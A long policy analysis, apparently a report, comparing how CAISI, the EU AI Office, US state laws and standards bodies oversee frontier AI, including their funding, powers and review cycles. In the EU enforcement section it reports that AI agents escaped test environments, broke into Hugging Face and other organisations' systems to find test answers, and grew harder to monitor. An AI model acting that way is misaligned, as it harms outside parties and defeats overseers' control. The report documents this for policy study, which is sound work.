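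The centre's testing is getting harder because companies now sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who checks only the booking would miss an agent that had charged the wrong person's card. There is still no standard way to check every step.

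The centre's evaluations, like AISI's, are measurements. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI has a role in the framework. To judge how long a delay should last, someone would have to simulate delays of different lengths in different futures.

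Suppose a new model can find weaknesses that hospitals need 45 days to repair, and a rival will release an equally capable model in 20 to 120 days. If the government keeps the first model off the market for 30 days, attackers will get a capable model before the repairs are complete, no matter when the rival releases its own. Delays of 45 and 90 days both protect the hospitals if the rival takes at least 45 days, but the 45-day delay holds the developer back for half as long. The centre's known work does not include this kind of calculation.

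CAISI does even worse on the fourth test. It has no plan to revise and no date for reviewing its work, and nothing obliges it to resume publishing. AISI has no timetable either, but it continues to publish.

### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That figure was a ceiling, because Congress had appropriated "up to" that amount. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly helps agencies replace old computer systems. Transformer therefore puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

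Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorising law sets up the programme and states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriations law, which Congress is supposed to pass every year, then provides the money. If Congress authorised $100 million for the centre and appropriated $10 million, the centre would have $10 million to spend. An authorisation is therefore weak evidence that the centre's funding will be stable, although it gives supporters a figure to cite when they argue for money each year.

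H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill to put the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That totals $120 million over six years, less than AISI gained from a single Budget on top of its regular funding. When the House Science Committee considered the bill in late June, its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he said it was not yet possible to know the right amount.

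Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer a different reason. A House rule prevents a bill like this one from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for the centre. Both reasons could be true. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, hinted at the ceiling when he said he wanted a higher figure but not one that would hold up the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for the $100 million. Kratsios also told Obernolte in July that the centre could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies.

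### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They released the 269-page discussion draft for comment before introducing any bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). H.R. 9363 makes more modest provisions for the same centre. The table lists provisions from H.R. 9363 as Obernolte introduced it, taken from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee later replaced that text with a substitute, which kept the $20 million.

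| Test | Now | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Administrative decision, voluntary testing | Statute, voluntary testing, no power to regulate | Statute, with power to license outside auditors |
| Modelling capacity | Evaluations | Evaluations, plus a yearly assessment of capabilities the director expects | Evaluations, plus testbeds that NIST and the Energy Department would run |
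| Funding stability | $10 million a year and a two-year loan | $20 million a year authorised for 2027–2032 | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029 |
| Revision cycle | None | Yearly report to Congress, expiry after five years | Limits on state AI laws expire after three years unless Congress renews them |

H.R. 9363 would not have prevented most of what happened to the centre in 2026. It would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but it sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal, so the administration could still have removed Burns. It would require the centre to publish standards and guidelines but let the director decide whether to publish evaluations of models. Information from a developer would stay secret unless the developer agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate that developer. These terms might persuade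 more companies to cooperate, but the public would learn less.

The bill would make the centre more permanent. The Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it by administrative decision, and Congress would receive a yearly report on its budget, goals and staff shortages. The five-year expiry would also force Congress to reconsider the centre, much as the end of the 2007 Colorado River guidelines forced Reclamation to write new ones. But if Congress did nothing, the centre would lose its legal basis, whereas a coastal plan in Louisiana takes effect if legislators fail to act.

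The Great American AI Act draft would have moved the centre out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. It would also have expanded the centre's role by having it license and oversee "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit AI models. The most advanced developers would have needed a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills, and the auditing provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Under that bill, the Commerce Department would license the auditors through a new Under Secretary for AI Security, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a conservative commentary by Amuse on X. Large developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow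 it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed organisation, which would continuously judge whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop this model of auditing, likes that the government could revoke an auditor's licence for poor work. It also wants officials to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Amuse on X worries about a shortage of auditors, arguing that if only three firms qualified and each took nine months to see a new client, the licensing rule would work much like a ban on small competitors. The bill tries to address this by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the auditor market every year for capacity, barriers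 to entry and independence. That is a better revision cycle than any in H.R. 9363, but it applies to the auditors, not the testing centre.

None of these bills is law. The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously, but neither it nor any other bill from the package had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a combined bill and a floor vote in December. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Republicans still wanted to pass the summer's draft before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, as a similar one did after the committee approved it in September 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed that bill, but *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee, 2024) lists no later action.

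The dispute over state laws is a bigger obstacle for the FRONTIER Act than the auditing rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not yet published the text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Other members of Congress would give the strongest powers to different agencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to shut down dangerous systems. A bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. If either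 proposal passed, Congress could create strong federal oversight of AI and leave CAISSI as weak as it is now.

### Influence and independence

People who want the centre closer to the White House can cite the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6. The centre had technical evidence, but the people who influenced the outcome worked in the White House or had influence with the president. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where decisions happen. Supporters also expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

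Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal makes this easier to believe if the Washington Post was right that the White House rejected him as director over his former employer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection and civil rights aside. Moving three senior people would also be a serious loss for a centre with less than a third of AISI's staff.

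Keeping the centre in the Commerce Department also poses a problem, because the department's purpose of promoting economic growth can conflict with a finding that a profitable model is dangerous. Some lawmakers have therefore considered moving the centre to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national security expertise, or to the State Department or the Pentagon. The role of government testers is also in some doubt now that companies have promised outside audits in a voluntary White House accord. One argument for government testers is that a company can dismiss an auditor it has hired but not a federal agency.

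Closeness to the White House would probably do less harm if the centre published its findings. Reclamation's modellers also work under a political appointee, but the agency had to publish the study behind its plan, which gave Nevada something to challenge in court. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House followed, ignored or changed its advice. H.R. 9363 would include the director in every White House process on AI policy and allow assessments to go straight to the National Security Council. This would give the centre much of the influence that supporters want without moving anyone, but the public would still see an evaluation only if the director chose to release it.

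## Regulators with legal powers: the EU AI Office and three US states

The European Union's AI Office has powers that neither AISI nor CAISSI has. It can require a developer to hand over documents, provide access to a model and adopt safer practices. In extreme cases the European Commission, to which the Office belongs, can take a model off the European market. These powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. US states have also passed laws on advanced AI, though these grant much narrower powers.

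### What the AI Office can demand

The Office directly enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Since August 2025, companies that offer these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control among these risks.

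The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This threshold works a little like a trigger, but it is based on the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The Commission can change the threshold and can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

For the first year, the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026) describes them as three steps in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can first request documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its independent scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, bring in outside experts and demand access, including to source code. It must consult a board of member states' representatives before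 an evaluation. Finally, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the second or third step. If the company then offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials have long settled cases in much the same way.

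The Commission can also fine a company that breaks the rules. If T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, then

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T.

A firm with a turnover of €200 million could pay up to €15 million, since 3 per cent of its turnover is only €6 million. A firm with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

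On the first test this is much stronger than anything AISI or CAISI has, since changing the Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states. The Office itself is less secure, because a Commission decision of January 2024 established it and in law it is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, any mention of the AI Office means the Commission. The people who would decide to recall an American model therefore also have to think about trade and diplomacy. An EU official told AFP that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers on American firms, because Europe depends on their technology (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

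### The first four months of enforcement

The Office began informal talks with companies in 2025, and these "technical compliance dialogues" are still its first choice. The European Commission says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. The first group covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.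 The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

Accidents during testing posed the bigger challenge. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. In September, Google reported a similar case with Gemini.

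On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to get their models under control and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed accounts of the incidents because it found their voluntary statements inadequate. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had at that point found no breach and imposed no penalty. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

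Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. His reading is plausible, since an agent that breaks into a working company is acting outside the laboratory, but no court has yet ruled on it. If the critics are right, the Office would have little power over a model in the months before it goes on sale, when its developer knows least about it.

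Legal powers have not guaranteed access either. After the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, the EU waited months to test it, and the official who spoke to AFP acknowledged that this could happen again. AISI had a similar experience in September, although it had only goodwill to rely on. The EU can penalise a company for refusing access, but the US government may have forbidden the company to grant it.

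Some of the criticism of the Office's pace may be premature. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Enforcement normally begins with information requests. The harder problem is that the Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

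### Staff, scientists and money

The Office's AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models, is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people just before the powers took effect. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports her saying that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, while the European Commission's *European AI Office* puts the total at more than 125. On either count, about three in ten work on safety. Others promote AI in fields such as robotics and health, or help national authorities apply the Act. AISI, which enforces no rules and cannot issue fines, has more than 100 technical staff.

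The AI Office has trouble hiring. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes pressure to balance nationalities, which narrows an already small pool of experts. Late in 2025 the Office was planning to hire another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. In 2026 legislators added to its workload by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The policy group Pour Demain thinks the Office needs at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

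A scientific panel of 60 independent experts makes up for some of this. Its members can carry out evaluations for the Office, and the panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which gives the Office legal grounds to evaluate a model. AISI's letter to the prime minister in November had no such legal effect. However, an alert doesn't oblige the Office to act, just as the last trigger on Lake Powell requires only a consultation. Alerts also depend on the experts' judgement rather than on a measured level. The panel first met only in the summer of 2026, around the time the Office's powers began.

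The Office's technical work is mostly developing tests and benchmarks and assessing models. In November it also gave its advisory bodies a review of recent AI capabilities and incidents. All this is measurement, and none of the Office's listed tasks involves simulating how different rules would perform across many futures.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the Commission uses such a simulation to decide whether to keep the threshold at 10^25, raise it to 10^26 or lower it to 10^24. A dangerous ability appears today in models trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations. In one future, training methods do not improve. In another, developers can soon produce the same ability with a tenth of the computing, 5 × 10^24 calculations.

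| Threshold | Methods stay the same | Methods improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | misses the model | misses the model |
| 10^25 | catches it | misses it |
| 10^24 | catches it | catches it |

The lowest threshold is the most robust for safety, but it would also cover many harmless models and strain a unit of about 40 people. A fuller analysis would include these drawbacks, and perhaps a rule that lowers the threshold when evaluations show that methods are improving.

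The Commission funds the Office from its own budget. Euronews (2024) reports that the Commission told member states it had not counted on additional financing in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027. It planned for about 100 staff, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within the Commission. The Office comes under the management plan of the directorate for digital policy, so it has to compete for money with the directorate's other work. Developers pay no fee towards it, and no law reserves money for it the way Louisiana's constitution does for the coast.

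The timing of the next review could make this worse. The Commission has to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Office needs more powers and resources, but the EU's next long-term budget is due to start seven months earlier. By the time a review could find the Office too small, governments will already have allocated most of the money.

### Review dates and the code of practice

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the review clauses in the Act as legislators passed it in 2024.

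| Date | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | High-risk categories, transparency duties and the system of supervision |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency |
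| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked |

These clauses do well on part of the fourth test, because the dates are set in law and the reports go to the European Parliament and the member states. The four-year reviews of the whole Act must also be public. No other AI body considered so far has comparable requirements. But the Act does not reserve money for research between reviews, and most of the reviews have not happened yet.

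In the four years between two such reviews, the sea at Southend would rise by about 14 mm at the recent rate. The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow almost 800-fold over the same period if it kept doubling every five months. The yearly reviews cover only two lists.

The code of practice can change faster. It explains how companies can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Office led companies, scientists and others in drafting it. Signing is voluntary, but Christoph notes that companies that refuse, as Meta had by May 2026, can expect more questions from the Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories. Under Article 56 of the Act, the Office must encourage and help with revisions of such codes, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Act sets no date for a new edition and includes no trigger, such as a serious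 incident, that would reopen the text. Any fixed timetable has to come from the code or the Office.

Companies that help to write a code may weaken it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, published a report in April 2025 on how it thought large technology firms had done so during the drafting of this code. The water agencies also consult the people their plans affect, but in Louisiana, for example, the board has to hold public hearings and legislators can reject the plan.

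### Did evidence or lobbying delay the high-risk rules?

Legislators revised the AI Act before much of it had taken effect, mainly by delaying the duties for "high-risk" systems. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for systems that companies use in decisions about matters such as jobs and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for systems built into products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied, and left the Office's powers over general-purpose models in place.

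The official explanation, given in the second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that check products. These delays made compliance a heavier burden than legislators had expected. This counts as evidence, since anyone can check whether a standard exists.

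Campaigners give a different explanation. In July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) objected to calls from parts of industry to "stop the clock". The signatories argued that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the newspaper also attributed weak enforcement to shortages of staff and money.

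Both accounts are probably partly right. Once the deadline was close and the standards were missing, some delay was hard to avoid. But the evidence concerned whether companies and authorities were ready, and nothing in the official reasons suggests that the systems had proved less dangerous. Postponement was also not the only option, because the Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications when standards were late. Lobbying seems to have influenced the legislators' choice of remedy more than it created the problem.

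When the lead time for the barrier grew, the Thames planners brought the decision forward because they had estimated when the old barrier would stop being good enough. European legislators had no estimate of when unregulated high-risk AI systems would do unacceptable harm, so they treated a longer lead time as a reason for a later deadline.

The final law improves on the Commission's first proposal in one way, by setting fixed dates. The proposal tied the new dates partly to whether the standards were ready, which would have worked like a trigger but might have rewarded anyone who worked slowly on them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses this change. It also explains that a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its maker later changes its design significantly, although separate rules apply to public authorities. Because of the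 delay, a company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements.

Another part of the Omnibus responded much more clearly to evidence. Apps that make fake nude images of real people had spread since 2024, so legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the AI Office is one of its enforcers, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators can evidently change the Act within a few months when the harm is visible and few people defend it.

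### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, receives the developers' reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. California can therefore learn about risks at a stage that Benifei and his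 colleagues believe the EU's Act does not cover.

The emergency office cannot inspect a model or stop a release. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer, for up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. Developers pay no fee under the law, so the work depends on the ordinary state budget.

From January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one based on computing power. This is a better revision cycle than AISI or CAISI has, although only the legislature can make the changes.

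Two other California bills dealt with private auditors, as the federal FRONTIER Act does. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have a state agency enrol AI auditors and collect complaints about them. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Neither proposal gave the state a planning role.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

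The choice of department could affect funding. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and recovers most of its costs from them. Charging AI developers in the same way would make an oversight office less dependent on yearly budget decisions, though it would carry the usual risk that the office is lenient towards the firms that fund it.

Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers, through SB 315.

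The California and New York laws require companies to write plans and let the state check whether they follow them. Neither requires the state to produce a long-term plan of its own. The emergency office in Sacramento must count last year's incidents, but nobody has to work out what California would do if they became ten times as common, or how long it would need to prepare. The EU's Act has the same gap, though its review clauses are far more detailed. Louisiana's law goes further and requires the coastal board to publish projects, costs and a schedule. Incident reports and risk summaries would still help a future planner, as decades of tide records helped the Environment Agency.

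Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the greater threat to these laws is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Under Trahan's milder version of the bill, California and New York could probably keep any requirements stricter than the federal ones, but companies would have a reason to dispute in court which rules are stricter.

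## Standards bodies

The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, but it does not specify in detail what process is adequate. Legislators left that to standards bodies, where companies, officials and other experts agree on written norms, such as how to test a product or which records to keep. Standards bodies cannot inspect or fine anyone. Their standards are normally voluntary, but they become hard to avoid once a government, a customer or an insurer relies on them.

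The EU has the most formal system for using standards in law. When the European Commission requests a standard, approves the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove by its own methods that it complies, which is harder for a small firm. American laws use standards more loosely. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

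Buyers can also make a standard compulsory. In 2017 a US executive order required federal agencies to use a cybersecurity framework the government had written for voluntary use. A hospital could refuse to buy software from an uncertified supplier, and an insurer could charge that supplier more.

### NIST and the US risk framework

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has a firmer mandate for its AI Risk Management Framework than for its testing centre. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to develop a voluntary framework within two years and update it periodically. NIST published the first version on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline. More than 240 organisations contributed, but NIST's staff wrote the text.

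The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants to use AI to sort emergency patients would name someone responsible for the system, list the patients its errors could hurt, measure how often it misses a heart attack, and then decide whether to fix, restrict or abandon it. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so it contains no trigger, meaning a set level of risk at which an organisation must act. One hospital could accept missing one heart attack in 100 and another only one in 1,000, and both would be following the framework.

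Congress votes on NIST's budget every year, while companies and universities contribute their employees' time. Much of this work goes through a consortium that NIST set up in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. NIST has since renamed it and opened it to new members, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

NIST has committed to formally reviewing the framework, with outside input, by 2028. In July 2025, before that review, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework. The request was not based on evidence about whether the framework works.

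NIST also writes companion guides, which let it respond to events much sooner. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans from a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST intends to adapt its cyber incident guidance to AI and to write voluntary principles for cases where a capable agent goes beyond its task during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

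### The international committee and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, created the international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017 and run it together. No government gave the committee a mandate, although some of the national bodies are government agencies. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size.

National bodies pay subscriptions, ISO and the IEC earn money by selling the standards, and employers usually pay for the experts' time. This funding protects the committee from any one legislature's budget decisions, but a large company can afford to send more people to more meetings than a charity can. The committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

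The best-known text from the ISO/IEC committee on AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, about six years after the committee began. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for those auditors. Certification is evidence that an organisation has a process for managing AI, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

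ISO requires a systematic review of every international standard at least once every five years. National bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and a committee can start a revision earlier. The review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due by the end of 2028.

### The European committee and its late standards

The European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, private organisations with 34 national standards bodies as members, set up the committee in June 2021. The national bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were following the work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early but do not draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to list a finished standard,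 and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it appears.

The Ombudsman was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that a few large companies dominate the committee. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Even on the committee's internal platform, the Commission could see only which national body had appointed an expert, not who employed them. In the committee's own survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the survey measures attendance rather than influence, and some of the independents may be consultants who have not named their clients. In slides for a January 2026 event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation said that only professional standard-writers can afford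 to take part.

The EU tries to correct the imbalance by paying about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, but the money covers all European standards, not just those on AI. It also gives CEN and CENELEC grants to write the AI Act standards.

Standards bodies also earn income from sales, which court rulings now threaten. The German body, DIN, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). European judges have held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public must have free access to them. The Commission has therefore proposed making about 3,650 of them free, according to the Romanian newspaper Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. Small firms would save money, but the standards bodies would need to replace the lost income.

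The committee has missed every deadline the Commission set for it. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Committee misses the deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
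| August 2025 | Committee misses the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | Commission lists the first standard, on quality management |

The Commission made its first request before legislators had finished the Act, so the experts started work on standards for requirements that could still change. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* asks how the committee could write solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

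Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 might have saved time, but the Commission ruled that it did not meet the Act's requirement for a quality-management system. One reason was that ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. If a bank's software wrongly refused loans to one ethnic group, the Act would treat the refusals as a harm even if the bank met its profit targets. The European committee therefore had to write a new standard, EN 18286.

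EN 18286 was listed in the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission requested it, although the Commission had allowed 23 months for the whole set of standards. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October. European standards take six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, so EN 18286 was still comparatively quick. The Act's original timetable was unrealistic because it assumed that a new committee could cover ten areas, including human oversight and cybersecurity, in about a third of the time that one European standard normally takes.

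The late standards contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties, which the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). In February, the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use its power to write substitute specifications.

The new dates may also be tight. In late October 2025, the quality-management standard was about to enter a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a draft, and the Commission listed the finished text a year later. Germany opened its enquiry on the risk-management draft in September 2026. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect around September 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

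The emergency measures save time but sacrifice some quality. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If a commenter noticed that a test for record-keeping could not detect deleted records, the committee would normally correct the test before publication. Under the emergency rule it could publish the flawed test, and companies that passed would have the presumption of conformity unless the Commission noticed the flaw and refused to list the standard.

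None of this work covers the most capable general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them and was pointing developers to the voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Fixed reviews without simulation

Standards bodies seem to do better on the fourth test than most AI bodies. ISO and NIST have both committed to a review by a known year, and neither needs a scandal or a new government to start one. European standards must also be reviewed at least every five years, and the emergency measures require the committee to begin the next version immediately after publication.

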